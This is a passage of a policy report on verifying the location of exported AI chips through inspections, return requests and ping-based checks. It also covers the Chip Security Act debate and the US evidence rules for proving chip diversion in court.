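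They expect returns to add only a small fraction to the work technicians already do when chips fail, but this holds only for large sites. At the 0.45 percent rate they cite, a yearly request for 59 chips would more than double the number that technicians remove at a site with 10,000 chips. At a site with 100,000, it would add about 13 percent. BIS could reduce the burden by lending replacements from its own reserve, as the researchers propose, or by drawing one sample from all the chips in a country. A national sample would show whether diversion there was widespread, but it would seldom catch one small operator diverting chips.

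Honest companies can also miss short deadlines. If 2 percent of lawful returns arrived late because of a public holiday or a courier's mistake, a site that had to send in 59 chips would have about a 70 percent chance of at least one arriving late. BIS would need to ask for an explanation when a single chip is late, and save its visits for sites with several late chips or chips that never arrive.

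| Method | Rated effectiveness | Access it requires | Use so far | Would it have exposed the replicas? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Established | Yes, if the inspector switched machines on |
| Fixed video | Medium | Relatively invasive, for set-up only | Relatively established | Only if cameras had covered the preparations |
| Directed walkthrough | Medium | Relatively invasive | Relatively established | Only if the auditor asked to see inside machines or have them run |
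| Random return request | High | Relatively invasive | New to export controls | Yes, if staff tested the chips |

The first three ratings columns come from Avellar and Grunewald, and the last is inferred from the prosecutors' account. The high rating for on-site inspection should apply only to the full procedure. A visit limited to reading labels would deserve a much lower rating.

### How much notice to give

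The researchers would let the choice between announced and unannounced inspections depend on the risk and the company's record. The Super Micro allegations are a strong argument for unannounced visits, since the group is said to have prepared the warehouse before the Commerce officer came.

Unannounced inspections are difficult to carry out abroad. BIS officers have no police powers in Malaysia or Singapore, so they need the company to let them in and usually need the host government to accept the visit. Data centres also house other customers' equipment, so their security staff can't admit visitors who arrive unannounced. If the person with access to the server room is away, the inspectors may not get to see the chips.

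If operators filed their inventory lists and rack maps twice a year, as validated end users already file reports, an inspector wouldn't have to ask for them just before a visit and so reveal that one was coming. Even if the inspector announces the date, keeping the sample secret until arrival preserves some of the benefit of surprise. An operator that doesn't know which 59 of its 10,000 chips the inspector will choose has to make sure that nearly all of them would pass.

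Keeping the sample secret would have helped little in the warehouse, where there were allegedly thousands of replicas, all with labels. Secrecy works when each check is hard to prepare for, and a test that runs the machine is far harder to prepare for than one that reads its label. A few days' notice does fairly little harm if the tests are good, but even a few hours could be too much if they are poor. An inspector can also return unannounced a week after a scheduled visit, when any equipment borrowed for the first visit may be gone.

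Return requests avoid much of this difficulty, because the holder gets only a day or two and nobody has to enter the building.

### Whether BIS has enough inspectors

BIS doesn't appear to publish how many of its checks abroad concern AI chips, so its staff and budget are the best guide to its capacity. Gerut (2026) reports in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* that Congress approved an additional $44 million for BIS, with more export enforcement posts and provision for export control officers in Taiwan and Finland. The Trump administration's 2027 budget request includes 1,077 positions. Gerut writes that this would double the export control workforce, which implies about 540 people now. These staff also handle licences and investigate goods other than AI chips, so only a small share can be inspecting data centres.

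The time needed on site is manageable. If testing one server took a quarter of an hour, a team could test 59 in about two working days. With travel, preparation and a report, it might spend a week on each site and visit about 45 a year. Five such teams could reach more than 200 sites, so a programme on that scale would need dozens of people. CNAS's estimate of 33 staff for its registry programme is similar. It may be harder to find people who can identify the hardware and to get permission for them to visit.

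Private auditors could do some of the work, but BIS has no system for accrediting them. The choice of auditor matters as much as the number of auditors, as the case of the alleged "friendly" auditor shows. A server builder earns money from the sale that its auditor might block, and the employees accused of interfering with Super Micro's audits worked on the sales side. BIS could avoid this conflict of interest by assigning the auditor itself and billing the exporter.

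Inspectors also need to decide where to go. In the late 1980s the IAEA relied heavily on routine inspections of facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. It later began to plan inspections using everything it knew about a country. Chip inspectors could similarly compare purchases, customs data, electricity use and company ownership to choose sites, including ones that no company had listed. Avellar and Grunewald would reserve on-site visits for high-risk exports and for sites where a cheaper check has turned up something odd. They would continuously run one such check, which measures how quickly a chip responds to servers at known locations.

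## Checking a chip's location remotely

Ping-based location verification can check a chip's location every day without a visit, whereas an inspection shows only where the chip is on the day of the visit. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the time the chip takes to return a signed reply gives a maximum distance between the chip and the server.

### How a reply limits distance

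The check builds on attestation, in which a powered-on chip signs a random number with its device key. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) describes a network of trusted "landmark" servers in data centres around the world, which would work like this:

1. A landmark sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number and sends it back.
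3. The landmark stops the clock when the reply arrives, and the checker verifies the signature.
4. The checker converts the delay into a maximum distance.
5. The checker repeats this with other landmarks and compares the result with the place where the chip should be.

Let *T* be the delay and *v* the speed of the signal. The signal travels out and back, so the distance *d* to the chip is at most half of what it could cover in that time:

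*d* ≤ *vT* / 2

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 kilometres of the landmark. A cautious checker would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, which raises the limit to 1,500 kilometres.

Suppose the landmark is in Singapore. The nearest large part of China, the island of Hainan, is roughly 2,000 kilometres away, so a 10-millisecond reply rules out China at either speed. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply through fibre.

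Real replies are slower than this minimum, because cables don't run in straight lines, network equipment adds delay and the chip needs time to sign. These delays make a chip look further away than it is. A fast reply therefore shows that the chip is near, but a slow one could come from a near or distant chip. If a chip in Kuala Lumpur took 30 milliseconds to answer the Singapore landmark, the limit would be 3,000 kilometres, which wouldn't rule out Shenzhen. AI Frontiers points out that a very wide range of possible locations can be a warning sign.

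Using more landmarks narrows the area. If the same chip replied to a landmark in Singapore in 8 milliseconds and one in Bangkok in 16, it would have to be within 800 kilometres of Singapore and 1,600 kilometres of Bangkok. The Singapore reply alone leaves Palembang in Sumatra and Kuching in Borneo as possibilities. The Bangkok reply rules out both, but Singapore and Kuala Lumpur remain possible.

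The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill, puts the accuracy of the method at about 50 miles (80 kilometres). At fibre speed, that requires a reply within 0.8 milliseconds, including the time to sign, so the landmark would have to be very close to the data centre. Ordinary connections can give much less accurate results. *AI Compute Governance Verifying AI Chip Location*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports ping times measured in British Columbia in September 2024. Amazon's cloud servers answered several times faster than Microsoft's, and the distance calculated for Microsoft's was long enough to cross the Pacific. The post doubles every distance by using the whole round-trip time instead of half, but correcting this would not remove the difference between the two companies' servers.

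The method is therefore better at showing that a chip is outside China than at showing that it is at its licensed address. A data centre in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, is only a few kilometres from Singapore, so a chip moved across that border could give almost the same readings as before.

### What a ping adds to the custody record

Most entries in a chip's custody record come from companies with an interest in what is recorded, but a ping's delay is measured by a server that the chip's holder doesn't run. If a registry lists a chip at a data centre near Kuala Lumpur and the chip responds to a ping from Singapore in 8 milliseconds, the chip could be at the listed address but can't be in China.

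Frequent pings also check a chip's location between inspections. A chip that responds from Kuala Lumpur every six hours can't have been flown to Shenzhen and back between responses, because the flights alone take longer.

The method can't locate a chip that is switched off or has no outside connection, so it misses chips in transit, in warehouses and in storerooms. This is a serious limitation because many known diversions began before anyone installed the chips, as in Operation Gatekeeper and, allegedly, the Super Micro case.

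A regulator can learn from a chip's failure to respond if it sets a deadline for each chip's first response. If Super Micro had needed a response from every chip within 30 days of delivery, the chips in the servers it sold to Company-1 would have missed the deadline, and non-working replicas could not have responded in their place. The rule might have been too late to stop the first servers from leaving, but it could have stopped later deliveries.

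A chip's failure to answer a location check is stronger evidence of diversion when few lawful chips fail to answer. Suppose 400 of 10,000 chips have gone to China and never answer. If 1 percent of the 9,600 lawful chips also fail to answer on a given day, there are 496 silent chips, and about 81 percent of them are diverted. If 10 percent fail to answer because their owners have switched them off or kept them offline, the diverted share falls to about 29 percent. A checker would need other evidence to decide which owners to question first.

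A ping also doesn't show who owns or uses the chip. A chip that never leaves Kuala Lumpur could serve a customer in China over the internet without any change in its replies. A reply from China doesn't prove a violation either, since the chip may have a licence.

A skilled and well-funded holder can also deceive the check, for instance after extracting the device key.

### How CSET compared the methods

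*Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen (CSET, October 2026), compares ways of locating exported chips. Feldgoise told Tavenner that they reviewed five kinds of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes pings, satellite positioning (GPS) and topology-based methods, which estimate a chip's location from the networks it connects to.

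CSET asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. CSET recommended that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets all four.

GPS works badly for locating chips in data centres. AI Frontiers explains that satellite signals often can't get through the walls, and that GPS is too easy to falsify. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the think tank that published Avellar and Grunewald's work, reached a similar view in *Location Verification for AI Chips* and found delay-based methods the most promising.

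Avellar and Grunewald of IAPS rated random requests to return chips for inspection as highly effective, while CSET found that mail-in inspections weren't secure enough. They may have assessed different procedures. Avellar and Grunewald's scheme includes a short deadline and trained staff, without which the holder would have more time to send the chip and the checker would have less reason to trust what arrived.

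To compare the two methods that passed, CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios. For each scenario, it modelled each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would be expected to detect. Physical inspections didn't detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario.

The ranking holds across all the inputs CSET varied, but the uniform result is weaker evidence for the assumptions that every scenario shared. For example, if every scenario overestimated how often a chip that fails to respond leads investigators to a smuggler, running more scenarios would not correct the error. After a diverted chip is detected, someone also still has to find out who sent it.

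Feldgoise accepts that pings have serious limitations and recommends supplementing them with physical inspections, especially to follow up leads. He expects location checks to help BIS by producing those leads and making smuggling more expensive, though he thinks nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter. CSET aims to help BIS detect and disrupt large smuggling rings, since it considers complete prevention impossible.

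### What a network would cost

The cost of site visits helps explain CSET's ranking. CNAS's registry budget of $9.9 million for 33 staff works out at $300,000 a person. At that rate, a team of two that visited 45 sites a year would cost about $13,000 a visit before travel, or about $226 a chip if it tested 59 chips each time.

A ping network has a large fixed cost and almost no additional cost per chip. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, IAPS estimated that a network would need 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. For a million exported chips, that is $2.50 to $12.50 per chip per year, however often the servers ping them.

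The cost of following up on chips that don't respond to pings is harder to predict. If these chips led to visits to 1,000 sites a year, the visits alone would cost about $13 million, more than the largest of these networks. The cost advantage of pings therefore depends on most lawful chips responding.

IAPS also gave a much lower figure in its paper on location verification, which estimated that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. That can't include 100 dedicated servers, which would cost $2.5 million at $25,000 each. Transformer interprets the IAPS figure as the cost of rolling out an update to the chips' firmware, the built-in software that runs them. A checker could also rent time on existing servers, as a demonstration on H100s did with Google's cloud.

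CSET's study put the number of landmarks at 39 to 500, according to the R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), a critical commentary from a Washington think tank. At IAPS's price, even 39 landmark servers would cost nearly $1 million a year. A small network might be enough if it covered only the countries where diversion to China is most likely.

CSET considered signing the replies in software, firmware or dedicated hardware. Software was the cheapest and least secure. Hardware was the most secure, but can't cover chips that buyers already have. CSET recommended firmware, which R Street calls merely the least bad choice. That is fair, but it isn't much of an objection, because a hardware-only rule would do nothing about the hundreds of thousands of chips already abroad.

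Remote location checks may not work on some older or simpler chips. A chip's reply would come from its trusted execution environment, a protected area that holds the attestation keys, and R Street notes that not every export-controlled chip has one.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor the performance of their chips across several data centres. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says the tool could also indicate which country a chip is in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the technology could prevent smuggling.

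A wire report, *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips*, described what appears to be the same software before its release. The software would use the chips' confidential computing features and the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. An Nvidia official said it would locate chips about as well as other internet-based services do. Customers could choose whether to install it.

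Fleet Intelligence is therefore evidence that Nvidia can locate chips whose owners cooperate. Like attestation, it is limited because a smuggler has no reason to take part. It could still help an honest buyer prove where its chips are, if Nvidia or the buyer shared the results with BIS. To use it for enforcement, a regulator would have to require a response from every exported chip and follow up on those that didn't respond.

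### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been considering such a requirement since May 2025, when Senator Tom Cotton and a bipartisan group in the House introduced matching versions of the Chip Security Act. That July, the White House's AI Action Plan called on the government to explore location verification for advanced chips. According to CSIS, the original bill covered chips and computers in export classes 3A090 and 4A090 and would have required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

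The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's main provisions. A "chip security mechanism" can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. The definition includes periodic on-site audits or inventories at the end user's approved destination, and Rehman lists ping-based location verification as another of about four options. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund describes a third option, certification by a US-headquartered company, or its subsidiary, that keeps secure control of the chips.

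The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern". The requirement applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", and it calls for techniques that are feasible and appropriate on the date the Act becomes law. An exporter could therefore make a legal argument that pings were not feasible on that date.

Supporters and critics also read the bill differently on who chooses the method. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a supportive piece from a conservative think tank, says companies can choose the method that suits them. Rehman reads the bill as leaving the choice to the Commerce Department. The quoted provision directs the department to require "a chip security mechanism" without naming one, so the department's rule would probably determine how much freedom exporters get. CSET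 recommends letting companies choose, but only from methods that meet its criteria.

Most of the deadlines are longer than in the 2025 version.

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce requires a mechanism on exported chips | 180 days after the Act becomes law | One year |
| Commerce issues a rule on reporting failed checks | 180 days | One year |
| Commerce finishes assessing stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years |
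| Commerce requires the stronger mechanisms it finds appropriate | Compulsory | Optional, within two years of the assessment |

If the March version became law in December 2026, exporters might not need any mechanism until December 2027, and requirements for stronger ones could come as late as the end of 2030.

The reporting rule could matter as much as the mechanism itself. Under the March text, companies would have to inform BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been illegally diverted, after a reasonable time to check or repair it. They would therefore have to report a chip that stops responding even if nobody had evidence of a crime. If many lawful chips were offline, they could make up most of the chips reported to BIS.

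Another clause of the March text lets Commerce record where each exported advanced chip is and who uses it, which would amount to the registry CNAS proposed in 2023. Rehman thinks the record should be compulsory, because it would help current enforcement and could later help verify treaties. It would also make pings more useful, since a reply shows a discrepancy only if somebody knows where the chip should be.

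The bill's supporters have tried to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reviews the versions that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed by October. Negotiators then produced a new text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), dated 8 December. Hindustan Times reported the next day that this text takes language from the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act (*New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions*, 2026).

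The December text is a bill for introduction in the House, so its chip provisions were not yet law. The defence act nearly always passes, but it may take only some of the Chip Security Act's language, and Congress may adopt different deadlines and definitions from the March ones.

### Whether the technology is ready

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members include Nvidia, opposes the bill. In July 2025 it and other trade groups asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider. In their letter, according to Transformer, they called for a comprehensive review of technical feasibility and standards before any legislation. In March 2026 the SIA described the tracking requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

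Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia told him something different. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), Foster told MIT Technology Review that when technical safeguards came up, Nvidia's reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". He added that the company never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment.

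Foster's account is weak evidence on its own, because he wants the bill to pass and has no document to support what he says. But Nvidia's public statements are consistent with it. AI Frontiers reported in May 2025 that the company had acknowledged it was technically feasible to develop a system that sent limited data, including location information. Fleet Intelligence followed seven months later.

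The two sides are partly discussing different tasks, updating existing chips and redesigning them. Nvidia can probably update an H100 so that it responds to a landmark, and IAPS thinks the system could be ready in as little as six months. Critics who call the original 180-day deadline unrealistic point out that major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, argues that no redesign is necessary because the key is already in the chip.

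It is harder to say how a system would perform across hundreds of thousands of chips in many countries, when some owners want it to fail. The trade groups want the technology validated globally before any mandate. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this a catch-22, because the groups cite a lack of deployment as evidence against deployment. A pilot would be a reasonable way out. BIS could first require pings for chips going to a few high-risk countries, such as the five in the November 2026 rule, and measure how many lawful chips fail to respond. IAPS similarly suggested that designers try the technology on chips with a particularly high risk of diversion.

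Nvidia has changed its position on whether AI chips are being diverted. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips, and that the supply chain had "sources of leakages".

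Even a system that worked perfectly would place most of the burden on companies that obey the law. Tech Policy Press warns that they would spend time and money on unproven systems and on reporting false alarms while smugglers carried on. CSET found that even imperfect pings produced more leads per dollar than inspections, which partly answers this concern. But honest companies would still have to explain why their spare chips were not responding.

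### Fears of a back door

Before Congress had passed any tracking rule, China's government accused Nvidia of putting back doors, or hidden ways into a system, in its chips. On 31 July 2025 China's cyber regulator met the company over "serious security issues" in its H20 chip, a weaker model made for the Chinese market, according to a news report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025). The regulator said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely. Nvidia replied that its chips contain no kill switches or back doors.

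The bill's supporters argue that pings need neither. A ping reveals that a particular chip answered a landmark within a certain time, but nothing about the model the chip is training or the data it is processing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund adds that data-centre operators already collect more revealing measurements, such as each chip's power consumption. It also rejects comparisons with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with built-in government access, because pings can't decrypt anything.

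The Action Fund goes too far in claiming that the bill forbids kill switches. The clause it quotes says that nobody may interpret the Act as requiring mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Commerce therefore can't use the Act to demand a kill switch, but Nvidia could still add one and Congress could require one later.

Foster already plans a stricter bill for 2027. According to Newsroom America, it would require licences to operate advanced chips, and a chip's licence would have to be verified before it could connect. A chip in a country whose relations with Washington had soured might then lose its licence. That is much closer to what China's regulator described. Foreign buyers therefore have some reason to ask what might follow a location rule, as well as what the current one contains.

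The Action Fund also says companies would keep the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This matches CSIS's description of the 2025 bill. The March 2026 reporting rule has a much lower threshold. It applies when there is a failure to confirm that a chip has not gone astray, so the government would learn about many more chips than the Action Fund suggests.

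R Street argues that a new network path into the trusted execution environment would weaken the part of the chip designed to protect customers' data, and that attackers could also target the landmark servers. The first risk already exists to some extent, since chips send attestation replies to remote checkers. A compulsory system would extend it to owners who don't currently use attestation, and a firmware flaw could affect every exported chip that had it. CSET's choice of firmware over software reduces the risk but does not eliminate it.

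An attack on the landmarks would do less damage if the system only measured location. If the servers went down for a day, chips would keep running and the record would have a gap. If chips needed permission from a server to run, as they might under Foster's next bill, the same outage could stop data centres from working.

Some critics worry more that foreign governments may distrust chips that report their location and buy from Huawei instead. Supporters reply that without verification the United States has to restrict exports broadly or tolerate smuggling, and that trusted countries could buy more chips if BIS could check where the chips were. Under the November 2026 rule, BIS could test this by offering easier licence terms to buyers whose chips answer pings. If buyers accepted, the fear of losing them to Huawei would look exaggerated.

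### Slow deadlines and predictable inspections

Rehman supports the bill's aim but considers the bill too weak. Rehman has no legal training and presents the criticism as a quick reading, but both complaints refer to specific wording.

The first complaint is that the deadlines, one year for a basic mechanism and up to four for stronger ones, are too long when smugglers may have moved hundreds of thousands of chips in two years. But the deadlines are upper limits, so Commerce could act sooner. Rehman suspects that industry pressure lengthened them.

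The second complaint is that the inspection option calls for "periodic" visits, which could be irregular but wouldn't have to be random or at short notice. An operator that knows when an auditor will arrive can prepare for the visit, as the Super Micro defendants allegedly did. Commerce could correct this in its rule by requiring both scheduled and unannounced visits, which nuclear inspectors make.

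The inspection option matters most for sites that can't use pings. Trade groups object that many data centres are air-gapped, meaning they have no outside network connection, and supporters reply that such sites can choose audits or certification instead. A smuggler could do the same. If an operator could avoid daily pings by saying its site was offline and accepting one scheduled visit a year, BIS would have less information about that site than about a cooperative one. To close that gap, Commerce could ask operators why their sites are offline and inspect those sites more often.

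## Proving a diversion in court

To punish someone for diverting a chip, the government has to prove what happened, not just find the chip. How strong the proof must be depends on the penalty. BIS can fine a company on weaker evidence than a prosecutor needs to send the owner to prison, and a court can confiscate chips without finding anyone guilty.

### Identifying the exhibit

In American federal courts, Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence (published by the U.S. House of Representatives) requires whoever offers an item in evidence to authenticate it by producing enough support for a finding that the item is what they claim it is. This is a low bar. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that under this standard, the judge asks only whether a jury could reasonably find the fact more likely than not. The jury then decides how much weight to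 give the item as evidence.

How much evidence is needed to support an exhibit depends on what the prosecutor claims about it. An agent who testifies that a server is the one she seized in Houston in June only has to recognise it. If the prosecutor also claims that a builder sold that server to a particular company, the agent can't confirm the sale, and the prosecutor needs the builder's records.

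*Chain of Custody and Identification of Real Evidence* (Giannelli, 1983) describes two main ways to identify a physical exhibit. A witness can recognise it if it has a distinctive feature, such as a serial number or an officer's initials. Courts have accepted guns and banknotes on this basis, and in one burglary case a coat button with a whale on it. If the item has no such feature, the prosecutor must establish a chain of custody by accounting for the people who had it.

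Interchangeable goods such as drugs need a chain of custody because one bag of powder looks much like another. In *United States v. Kulik* (1998), the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a truck that had overturned in Oklahoma and spilled more than 11,000 pounds of marijuana. An agent sent eleven samples to a laboratory. The samples came back with different weights, and the reports gave the wrong certified-mail number. The court still upheld their use as evidence because the agent and the chemist both testified that the samples were in the same condition as before. It left the discrepancies for the jury to weigh.

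*Kulik* is not binding precedent, but the Supreme Court has accepted the same principle. In footnote 1 of *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the majority agreed that gaps in the chain "normally go to the weight of the evidence". Prosecutors don't have to call everyone who handled an item and can choose which steps matter enough to prove. But if they offer testimony about a step and the defendant objects, the witness must appear in person.

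Two H100s look alike, but each has its own serial number and device key. The choice of identifier matters under the test the Tenth Circuit (1999) applied, which lets testimony alone authenticate an item that is unique, readily identifiable and relatively resistant to change. A sticker meets the first two conditions but not the third, since anyone can peel it off. A device key meets all three fairly well, although a witness needs equipment to read it.

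### A chain that starts at the seizure

Evidentiary custody normally begins at the seizure, so even a perfect custody form does not show how an H100 reached the warehouse where agents found it. To prove that, the prosecutor needs sales records, witnesses and messages.

Lawyers disagree about when the chain of custody starts. Indiana's courts have held that it starts only when the police take possession, because the state can't be held responsible for what happened earlier. Giannelli thinks this misunderstands the purpose of the chain, which is to make sure that an exhibit is relevant to the crime. If a chip matters because someone exported it illegally, the prosecutor has to connect it to that export, either through a chain of custody or in some other way. On either view, careful storage by the police can't make up for missing sales records.

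How long the chain of custody must run depends on what the exhibit is for. In an Ohio drug case, police bought LSD with banknotes whose serial numbers they had recorded. The court required the chain for the banknotes to run until the trial, where a witness identified them, but the chain for the LSD only until the chemist tested it. A seized chip can be identified in court by its serial number, like the banknotes, but it can also be tested, like the LSD. An attestation result is evidence about the seized chip only if the agents can show that it is the chip they tested. The UNC School of Government's *Real Evidence*, a manual on North Carolina law, warns that without a chain, an item whose importance depends on test results may not be relevant at all.

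Losing a chip after testing it could damage the case, even though the test result would still be relevant. Some courts recognise a defendant's right to have evidence tested again. Colorado's Supreme Court upheld the suppression of evidence about a defendant's severed fingertip, found at the scene of a killing, because the police had not kept the fingertip. Agents who seize chips should therefore keep them in working order so that the defence can run its own attestation.

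Chips have an advantage over drugs as evidence because they carry device keys. If agents record each key's certificate at the seizure and later lose track of a chip for a week, a new attestation can show that they have the same chip back. The attestation can't show that the server's disks are unchanged, so agents should copy the disks at the start.

### Getting records admitted

Most evidence about a chip's earlier life consists of records, which must also get past the rule against hearsay. Hearsay is a statement made outside the current trial and offered to prove that what it says is true. Courts exclude it unless an exception applies. For a sales ledger, the usual exception is Rule 803(6), on business records. Someone with knowledge must have supplied the information at or near the time, and the business must have made and kept such records as a regular practice. The other side can still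 keep the ledger out by showing that the source or the circumstances make it untrustworthy.

The company's record keeper doesn't usually have to testify in court, because Rule 902(11) allows a written certificate to establish the same facts if the other side gets notice and a chance to challenge it. The certificate has to cover every requirement. A Justice Department filing cites a case between the chip companies Rambus and Infineon in which a court rejected certificates, several of which failed to state that making such records was a regular practice.

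Two more provisions took effect in December 2017. Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify that an electronic system produces accurate results. Gregory Joseph, a trial lawyer, gives the example of a security system's entry and exit records, which would include a data centre's door logs. Rule 902(14) covers copies of data from a device such as a phone. The person certifying the copy normally compares its hash value, a short string calculated from the whole contents, with that of the original. If the two values match, the copy and the original are almost certainly identical.

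Neither certificate proves that the contents are true. According to the committee notes to the U.S. Courts' *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence*, a defendant can still object to hearsay on a hard drive, or deny having put the information there. A certificate can show that a spreadsheet came from a particular computer, but the figures in it may still be wrong.

Some of the most useful records in a diversion case avoid the hearsay rule altogether:

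- A false shipping paper is not hearsay when the prosecutor offers it as false, because nobody is asking the jury to believe it.
- A defendant's own messages are not hearsay when the prosecutor uses them against that defendant. The same is true of a fellow conspirator's messages, if the judge finds that the sender wrote them during the conspiracy and to further it.
- A reply that a chip signs automatically is generally not hearsay, because the rules define a statement as something a person asserts.

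In a criminal trial, the defendant also has a constitutional right to confront the witnesses. In *Melendez-Diaz*, the Supreme Court held that the prosecution could not use sworn laboratory certificates identifying a substance as cocaine in place of the analysts' testimony, because the analysts had written them for the trial. Ordinary business records are different because companies create them to run their affairs. Nvidia's routine attestation logs would probably count as business records, but a report an Nvidia engineer wrote for the prosecution would not, so the engineer would have to testify.

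This affects inspection reports too. Rule 803(8) lets courts admit many public records, but in criminal cases it excludes what law-enforcement officers observed. A BIS agent who found 400 chips missing would almost certainly have to testify about the visit in person. The affidavit by Fox, the BIS agent in Operation Gatekeeper, could support an arrest, but prosecutors could not give it to the jury in place of his testimony.

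Prosecutors must also prove that BIS never issued a licence. A BIS official can certify that a diligent search found none, and prosecutors must give notice at least 14 days before trial that they plan to use the certificate. If the defendant objects within seven days of the notice, the official has to testify.

### Registry entries and foreign ledgers

An entry in an AI chip registry would contain at least two statements, the company's report to BIS and BIS's record of that report. Under Rule 805, each statement must separately satisfy an exception to the hearsay rule or fall outside it. BIS's record would probably qualify as a public record. The company's report could be admitted as a business record or, if the defendant's company had made it, as the defendant's own statement. If both parties had signed the transfer, their signatures would help prove who had agreed to it.

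A defence lawyer might argue that BIS built the registry to catch smugglers, so its entries are testimony. The argument is weak for routine entries, since most of them would describe lawful sales and never reach a court. It would be much stronger against an official's written explanation of what the registry showed. In *Melendez-Diaz*, the majority noted that court clerks could traditionally certify a copy of a record but not interpret it.

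The same rules would apply to a blockchain. An expert could certify that an entry came from the ledger and was unaltered, but the defendant could still argue that a company had recorded false information in the first place. For a large fleet, Rule 1006 lets a party present a summary or chart of records too long to examine in court, as long as the other side can inspect the originals. A jury wouldn't have to read the 25,000 links that identify the parts of 1,000 servers.

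Furman's committee has drafted a Rule 707 that would require AI output offered without an expert to meet the standards for expert testimony. In May 2026 it held the draft back for further study. The draft defines artificial intelligence as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. That definition probably covers the classifier that told two L40 processors apart by their timing, but not a signature check that follows fixed steps.

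Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate a system's output, such as a location log, by describing the system and showing that it works accurately. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* (2026) examines how federal courts have used the rule since 2020, amid discussion of abolishing it. A memo for the rules committee cautioned that abolition could complicate the use of simple machine-generated evidence, which could include ping logs.

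Many of the records in a diversion case are abroad. For criminal trials, the U.S. Code's *Foreign records of regularly conducted activity* allows a foreign company's record keeper to certify business records in writing. The certificate must be one that it would be a crime to falsify in that country. The prosecution has to give notice early, and a defendant who doesn't object before the trial normally loses the right to object. In the Ninth Circuit's *U.S. v. Agia* (1992), the trial court had accepted a Singapore travel agency's records, certified by an employee under threat of Singapore's perjury laws. A server reseller's ledger could be admitted the same way.

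Obtaining the ledger is harder than getting it admitted. BIS can issue subpoenas, but a reseller in Kuala Lumpur with no American business may ignore them, and an owner under suspicion has little reason to certify the ledger. Investigators may do better with a cooperating employee, or with records of the same sale held by an American bank or email provider.

### Three standards of proof

| | Criminal prosecution | BIS administrative case | Civil forfeiture |
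|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A jury, in most contested cases | An administrative law judge recommends; a senior Commerce official decides | A federal court |
| Standard of proof | Beyond reasonable doubt | More likely than not | Usually more likely than not; sometimes only probable cause |
| State of mind | Wilfulness, for export-control crimes | Usually none | None for the goods themselves, though an innocent owner may have a defence |
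| Rules of evidence | Apply, with the right to confront witnesses | Don't apply | Apply, without that right |
| Possible result | Up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine per violation | A fine and loss of export privileges | Loss of the goods or money |

The U.S. Code's *Penalties* section for export controls makes only wilful violations a crime. Courts generally take this to mean that the defendant must have known the conduct was unlawful, but not necessarily which regulation it broke. As in Gatekeeper, prosecutors can also charge smuggling, which requires a knowing or fraudulent export that breaks the law. An exporter who carelessly trusted a dishonest reseller has committed neither crime.

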